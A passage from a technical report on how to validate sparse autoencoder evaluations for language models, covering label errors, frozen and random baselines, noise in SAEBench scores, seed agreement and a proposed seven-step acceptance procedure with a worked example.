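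If a few latents don't close the gap, the missed examples may explain why. No sensible narrower label covers every word starting with S except "short", so that gap looks like an SAE failure. The interventions confirmed this by showing that another latent supplied the missing direction. A split between English and French is more natural, and the model may represent "living room" separately in each language. But if a probe trained only on English examples also works on French, the activations probably contain a shared direction that the SAE has failed to isolate.

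Another SAE trained on the same activations can provide further evidence. The SAE with 300 latents had a single latent for female words, including "Lily", so one direction can cover them all. But a small SAE may merge separate features, so the researcher should check that changing the activation along this direction affects the model's treatment of "Lily" and the other words alike.

The model may also represent the property too weakly for the comparison to be useful. In the small model Pythia-160M, Matryoshka SAEs lost their advantage at removing spurious correlations. Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to the model's weaker representations of concepts such as professions. If they are right, we can learn little about the SAEs from this result.

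Sometimes the labels are wrong. In CoLA, a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that often fired on ungrammatical-looking sentences labelled as grammatical. They asked three language models to judge 1,000 sentences, and the majority disagreed with 25% of the labels. On the sentences with disputed labels, this single latent agreed with the majority more often than a logistic regression trained on the original labels did. The majority may sometimes be wrong, since an earlier check by native speakers had disputed only 13% of the labels. Still, label errors affect a probe's training but not an SAE's, so researchers should read the sentences on which the two disagree before counting the disagreements against the SAE.

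## Controls, noise and the criteria for passing

Even with correct labels, a test can give a good score to a dictionary that has learned nothing, or a poor score to a perfect one. Researchers can check for both problems by running the test on an oracle, a dictionary that is correct by construction, and a control, a dictionary that is at least partly meaningless by construction. The oracle should score near the maximum and the control near chance.

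A trained SAE's score is easier to interpret alongside the oracle and control scores. Suppose the oracle scores 0.95 and the SAE scores 0.75. If the control scores 0.50, the SAE has covered (0.75 − 0.50) / (0.95 − 0.50) = 56% of the distance from the control to the oracle. If the control scores 0.70, the same SAE has covered only 20%.

### Frozen baselines

Korznikov and colleagues built controls for real language models by fixing part of an SAE at random values and training the rest as usual. They used three versions:

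- With a *frozen decoder*, every latent keeps a random direction, and training determines only when it fires and how strongly.
- With a *frozen encoder*, every latent responds to a random direction in the activations, and training determines only its threshold and its decoder direction.
- With a *soft-frozen decoder*, the decoder directions start at random and can move, but their cosine similarity with their starting values must stay at or above 0.8. After each training step, the procedure pulls back any direction that has moved too far.

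They trained these SAEs and ordinary ones on layers 12 and 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, with 32 latents per dimension. The table shows averages over three seeds for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160. Probing measures how accurately the best one or five latents predict labelled concepts, and causal editing is measured by the RAVEL score.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
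|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma layer 12, fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Llama layer 16, fully trained | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.53 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.49 |

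According to the paper's abstract, the baselines match trained SAEs, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. The interpretability score measures how well one language model can use another's description of a latent to predict which texts activate it. The baseline scores combine results from different baselines. The 0.69 comes from the frozen decoder, which reached only 0.55 on causal editing, and the 0.73 comes from the soft-frozen decoder.

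"Match" is also too strong for other reasons. In the paper's significance tests, trained SAEs were better than the baselines in 21 of 30 comparisons on one-latent probing and in 20 of 30 on causal editing. Where a test found no significant difference, three seeds are too few to show that the two SAEs are equally good. Still, partly random SAEs score close to trained ones on probing, so a good probing score cannot by itself show that an SAE has found the right features.

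The editing results for Llama are of little use for comparing the baselines with the fully trained SAE, because an edit that changes nothing scores about 0.5 and even the trained SAE reached only 0.53. The scores at layer 19 of Gemma were similar, between 0.49 and 0.51. Only the scores at layer 12 of Gemma are spread widely enough to show a difference between the trained SAE and the baselines.

Korznikov and colleagues suggest that random latents do well in probing because the dictionaries are so large. Among 73,728 latents, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance, and the probing procedure uses the labels to find them. The frozen-decoder baseline has a further advantage because its encoder is fully trained, and probing uses only the latents' firings, which come from the encoder.

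### Whether a soft-frozen decoder is still random

A cosine of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees. Korznikov and colleagues argue that a decoder kept within this angle of its starting directions is still essentially random. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the probability that an arbitrary feature lies within 37 degrees of any of the 73,728 starting directions is below 10⁻³¹⁵. A soft-frozen latent therefore has practically no chance of pointing exactly along a given feature.

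Training can turn a latent's direction substantially toward a feature without aligning the two exactly. If the direction keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting value, it can still have a component of √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 along a feature perpendicular to that value. In 2,304 dimensions, that is nearly 29 standard deviations above the average for a random direction, yet the latent would fail the usual recovery threshold of 0.8.

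When the frozen and soft-frozen decoders both started from uniformly random directions, their explained variance was 0.43 and 0.79, compared with 0.85 for the fully trained SAE. Allowing the decoder limited movement thus closed 84% of the gap between the frozen decoder and the fully trained SAE. It also raised the causal editing score from 0.56 to 0.73, but left the one-latent probing score almost unchanged (0.67 and 0.66).

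Tightening the limit to 0.95 lowered explained variance to 0.69 and causal editing to 0.68. Even at that limit, a latent could have a cosine of 0.31 with a feature. The soft-frozen results show that an SAE can edit facts well with directions that remain mostly random, but the frozen decoder's score of 0.55 suggests that it could not do so with entirely random ones.

The soft-frozen baseline is still worth including because trained SAEs may also keep much of their random initialisation. One ordinary JumpReLU SAE reached an explained variance of 0.80 after 5% of its training, compared with 0.86 at the end, while most of its decoder directions were still close to their starting values. Researchers could easily check this by reporting the cosine similarity between each latent's first and final decoder directions.

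### Language models with random weights

Another control randomises the language model instead of the SAE. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. In one version, the random weights had the same mean and variance as the trained ones. For the largest model, the interpretability scores of the trained and random versions overlapped. The gap was wider for small models, which fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that such scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

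The probes on a random Pythia-1B showed that a random model's activations still carry information about the text, so an SAE that scores highly on them has not necessarily failed. If an activation is a sparse sum Σ fᵢdᵢ, multiplying it by a random matrix W gives Σ fᵢWdᵢ, which is also a sparse sum, with the same firings and new directions. An SAE can therefore find latents for individual tokens, and they may describe the random model correctly. However, a high score is not evidence that the model *learned* what the latents represent.

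To remove this structure, Heap and colleagues also gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred. Interpretability then fell almost to chance, so the score can detect when there is no consistent information.

The number of different tokens that activate a latent did help separate trained models from random ones. In trained models, latents in later layers fired on a wider variety of tokens, while in random models they still fired on only one or a few. Heap and colleagues measured this variety by the entropy of each latent's firing across tokens. Entropy is only a rough sign of abstraction, because it was also high when each token was given a new random vector every time it appeared.

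### Noise in SAEBench

Chanin audited SAEBench, the set of tests described in the previous section, by measuring the noise in its scores, tracking the scores during training, and comparing them with planted ground truth.

To measure noise, Chanin ran each test five times on the same public SAE for Gemma-2-2B, which has about 65,000 latents. One-latent sparse probing had a mean of 0.722 and a standard deviation of 0.009. If a researcher tests two SAEs once each, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation √2 times as large. Five runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, so the multiplier for 95% confidence is 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96. The smallest reliable difference is then

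2.78 × √2 × 0.009 ≈ 0.035.

| Measure | Mean score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, one latent, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Sparse probing, one latent, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Causal editing (RAVEL) | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 10 latents | 0.025 | about 0.04 |

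For targeted probe perturbation, the smallest reliable difference is larger than the score itself. Sparse probing is much less noisy with 113 datasets than with five, probably because errors on individual datasets average out.

The calculation that gives 0.035 for this SAE gives between 0.012 and 0.024 for the three others that Chanin tested. Repeating the evaluation lowers the threshold. With three runs per SAE, the audit's formula gives about 2.3 standard deviations, or 0.02 (the audit's text gives 1.6 standard deviations, which does not follow from the formula).

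The threshold also covers only the noise from evaluating a finished SAE. Retraining the SAE with another seed can change the score by more than that. Chanin trained four slightly different variants of Matryoshka SAE with three seeds each and scored them at several points during training. For one-latent probing on five datasets, differences between seeds accounted for 71% of the variance and differences between variants for only 5%, and the variant that scored best was different for each seed.

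Only seven of the 34 scores in this experiment differed clearly between the variants. Four of the seven measured basic properties such as reconstruction error, one measured causal editing, and two came from versions of probing on 113 datasets. The variants were very similar, so their true differences may have been tiny, but researchers who develop SAEs often need to compare variants this similar.

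### Trends during training and correlation with planted truth

Scores on a good measure should usually improve as an SAE trains. Chanin tracked two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs over 1.5 billion training tokens. Scores for sparse probing, interpretability and causal editing improved, but targeted probe perturbation scores got worse for all four SAEs when 50 or more latents were removed. Spurious correlation removal scores got worse for both BatchTopK SAEs even at the standard setting of 10 latents.

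Chanin treats these declines as clear evidence against the measures. The declines are suspicious, but training can also make an SAE worse. In the earlier toy test, an SAE with too low an L0 moved away from the correct solution during training.

Planted features provide stronger evidence because they show which SAEs are better. Chanin built versions of the tests for SynthSAEBench and scored 35 SAEs with 4,096 latents each, covering five types at seven L0 values. Chanin then compared each test's ranking of the SAEs with their ranking by MCC, the average cosine similarity between matched latents and planted directions. Agreement is measured by rank correlation, where 1 means the rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated.

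Sparse probing results correlated fairly well with the ground truth. When the task was to detect a single planted feature, the correlation was 0.70 for probes using one latent and 0.49 for probes using 16. With 16 latents, this task was too easy to separate good SAEs from better ones, because almost every SAE was more than 99% accurate even though their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. On harder tasks that combined two or three features, the correlation with 16 latents rose to between 0.82 and 0.87.

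Targeted probe perturbation had a correlation of −0.03 at its standard setting. Its correlation was higher, at 0.42, on planted features so rare that the SAEs were not expected to have latents for them, although a valid test should do worse on such features.

At its standard setting, which removes 10 latents, spurious correlation removal had a correlation of 0.65, but it ranked an oracle with the true directions and firings of the 4,096 most common features below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. A measure can therefore rank imperfect SAEs roughly correctly and still give a low score to one that is better than all of them. Removing 500 latents instead reversed the correlation to −0.64.

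The audit does not explain the oracle's poor result. The cause may be that the test always removes ten latents, while the oracle represents the unwanted attribute with only one or two. The other eight or nine removals could damage something else. Letting the number of removals vary with the dictionary would test this.

The audit also included two controls on a real SAE for Gemma-2-2B. Shuffling the decoder, as described earlier, left five-latent probing at 0.86 and interpretability at 0.79, but reduced causal editing from 0.70 to 0.29. Probing and interpretability therefore measure only when the latents fire, and would not reveal that every latent had the wrong direction. The second control, an SAE with random weights and the same L0, scored 0.74 on five-latent probing, so the baseline for this test should be 0.74 rather than the 0.50 expected from guessing.

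### Agreement across seeds

When the ground truth is unknown, researchers can train an SAE again with a different random seed and check whether the same latents appear. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, matched the latents of such SAEs twice, once by their encoder weights and once by their decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine of at least 0.7. About 30% of latents were shared between SAEs with 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B, and 42% between SAEs with 33,000 latents for Pythia-160M. The best matches between random dictionaries of 33,000 latents would have cosines of only about 0.16, so 42% is far more than expected by chance.

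Agreement between seeds falls as the dictionary grows. Peng and colleagues found that 92% of latents matched across seeds in SAEs with 512 latents, 87% with 4,096 and 55% with 32,768. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports 93% for an SAE with 15 latents. A high percentage is therefore much less impressive for a small dictionary. Barez and colleagues recommend reporting agreement alongside reconstruction error.

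The seeds must also differ. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's researchers that all the SAEs in the Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. Similarities between those SAEs may partly reflect the shared seed.

*Position* (2025) argues that researchers should give more weight to agreement between trained dictionaries. It distinguishes the MCC between two trained dictionaries from the MCC between a trained dictionary and the ground truth, and suggests using synthetic data to check how well the first predicts the second. This check is necessary because SAEs can learn similar dictionaries that are all wrong, as happened with the colours and shapes.

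L1 SAEs provide another reason not to rely on agreement between training runs. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 that differed only in their initial weights. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and 10% reappeared in at most 5%. For L1 SAEs with a similar L0, the figures were 81% and 0.3%. Yet these L1 SAEs reconstructed the activations less well, and L1 SAEs generally did poorly at recovering the planted features in SynthSAEBench. Choosing the SAE type with the most agreement could therefore lead to recovering fewer features.

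Conversely, two SAEs can have different latents even if all of them are correct. Suppose a model has 16,384 equally important features and two SAEs each learn a random 4,096 of them perfectly. They would share only about 25% of their latents. Something like this may happen in real models, since many of the unshared latents that Paulo and Belrose examined were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

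SAEs can also find the right subspace but divide it differently across seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues planted 100 features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features lying in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly with every seed. Latents for the 20 reappeared only about 25% of the time, although the SAEs found roughly the right plane. In such a case, disagreement between seeds is a good reason not to rely on the individual latents, but it does not mean that the SAEs have learned nothing about that part of the activations.

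Measuring agreement can still reveal a failure that interpretability scores do not. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, but latents could still get high interpretability scores.

### An acceptance procedure

The checks below all come from published work, but their order, the rule that a claim must pass every one, and the matching of controls to measures in step 3 are this report's synthesis. Nobody has tested the procedure as a whole. It is best to set the thresholds for passing in advance. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of SAEs for networks that solve physics equations, wrote its predictions and thresholds into the scoring code and stored a timestamped record of that code before training the networks for the final test.

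1. *The task is solvable.* A supervised method with access to the answers does well, like the probes that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained on SynthSAEBench.
2. *An oracle passes.* With planted features, the oracle has the true directions and firings, as in the audit by Chanin. For ordinary text, a supervised dictionary like that of Makelov and colleagues is the nearest substitute.
3. *A random control fails.* Measures of firing need a random or frozen encoder, and measures of direction or editing need a frozen or shuffled decoder. Claims about what the language model has learned also need a model with random weights.
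4. *Negative controls stay near chance.* Shuffled labels are the simplest. Planted features outside the SAE's dictionary are less clear-cut, because correlated latents can legitimately help to predict them.
5. *The result holds for several seeds.* Researchers should train the SAE and its controls at least three times each.
6. *The difference exceeds the noise.* It should be larger than both the evaluation noise and the variation between training runs.
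7. *An intervention confirms the result.* Changing the latents changes the model's output as predicted, and more selectively than the same change does with a control.

The first four steps check whether the task is a sound test of the SAE. If one of them fails, the researcher needs a better task and has learned nothing about the SAE. A failure in any of the last three steps counts against the claim about the SAE.

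The results of Korznikov and colleagues can be used to test the claim that single latents in the BatchTopK SAE for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B detect labelled concepts better than latents with random encoder directions do. The SAE scored 0.721 on one-latent probing.

| Step | Evidence | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Solvable task | Probes on whole activations reached 94% in the smaller Pythia-1B | Probably passes | Inference from SAEBench |
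| 2. Oracle | A perfect latent for a single planted feature would detect it without error | Passes for single features | True by construction |
| 3. Random control | The frozen encoder scored 0.638 | Lower, but well above 0.50 | Published score; choice of control is synthesis |
| 4. Negative control | No published result with shuffled labels | Missing | Synthesis |
| 5. Several seeds | Three, with standard deviations of 0.026 (trained) and 0.013 (frozen encoder) | Passes | Published |
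| 6. Noise | The difference is 0.083 | Passes | Published scores and threshold |
| 7. Intervention | Causal editing scored 0.720, against 0.641 for the frozen encoder | Passes | Published |

The difference in step 6 is well above 0.035, but that threshold accounts only for evaluation noise. With three seeds and the standard deviations in the table, a standard significance test requires a difference of about 0.054, which the result also exceeds.

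The claim is therefore likely to hold, but it cannot pass until someone runs the probes with shuffled labels. It is also modest, because if the ceiling is about 0.94, as in Pythia-1B, the SAE covers only (0.721 − 0.638) / (0.94 − 0.638), or 27%, of the distance from the control to the ceiling. This is weak support for the stronger claim that the SAE has a separate latent for each concept.

Using the frozen decoder as the control would change the result. The frozen decoder scored 0.692 on one-latent probing, and the difference of 0.029 from the trained SAE is below both thresholds. But one-latent probing ignores the decoder, so this small difference is not evidence that the learned directions are useless. Causal editing does depend on the directions, and on that test the trained SAE scored 0.72 and the frozen decoder 0.55.
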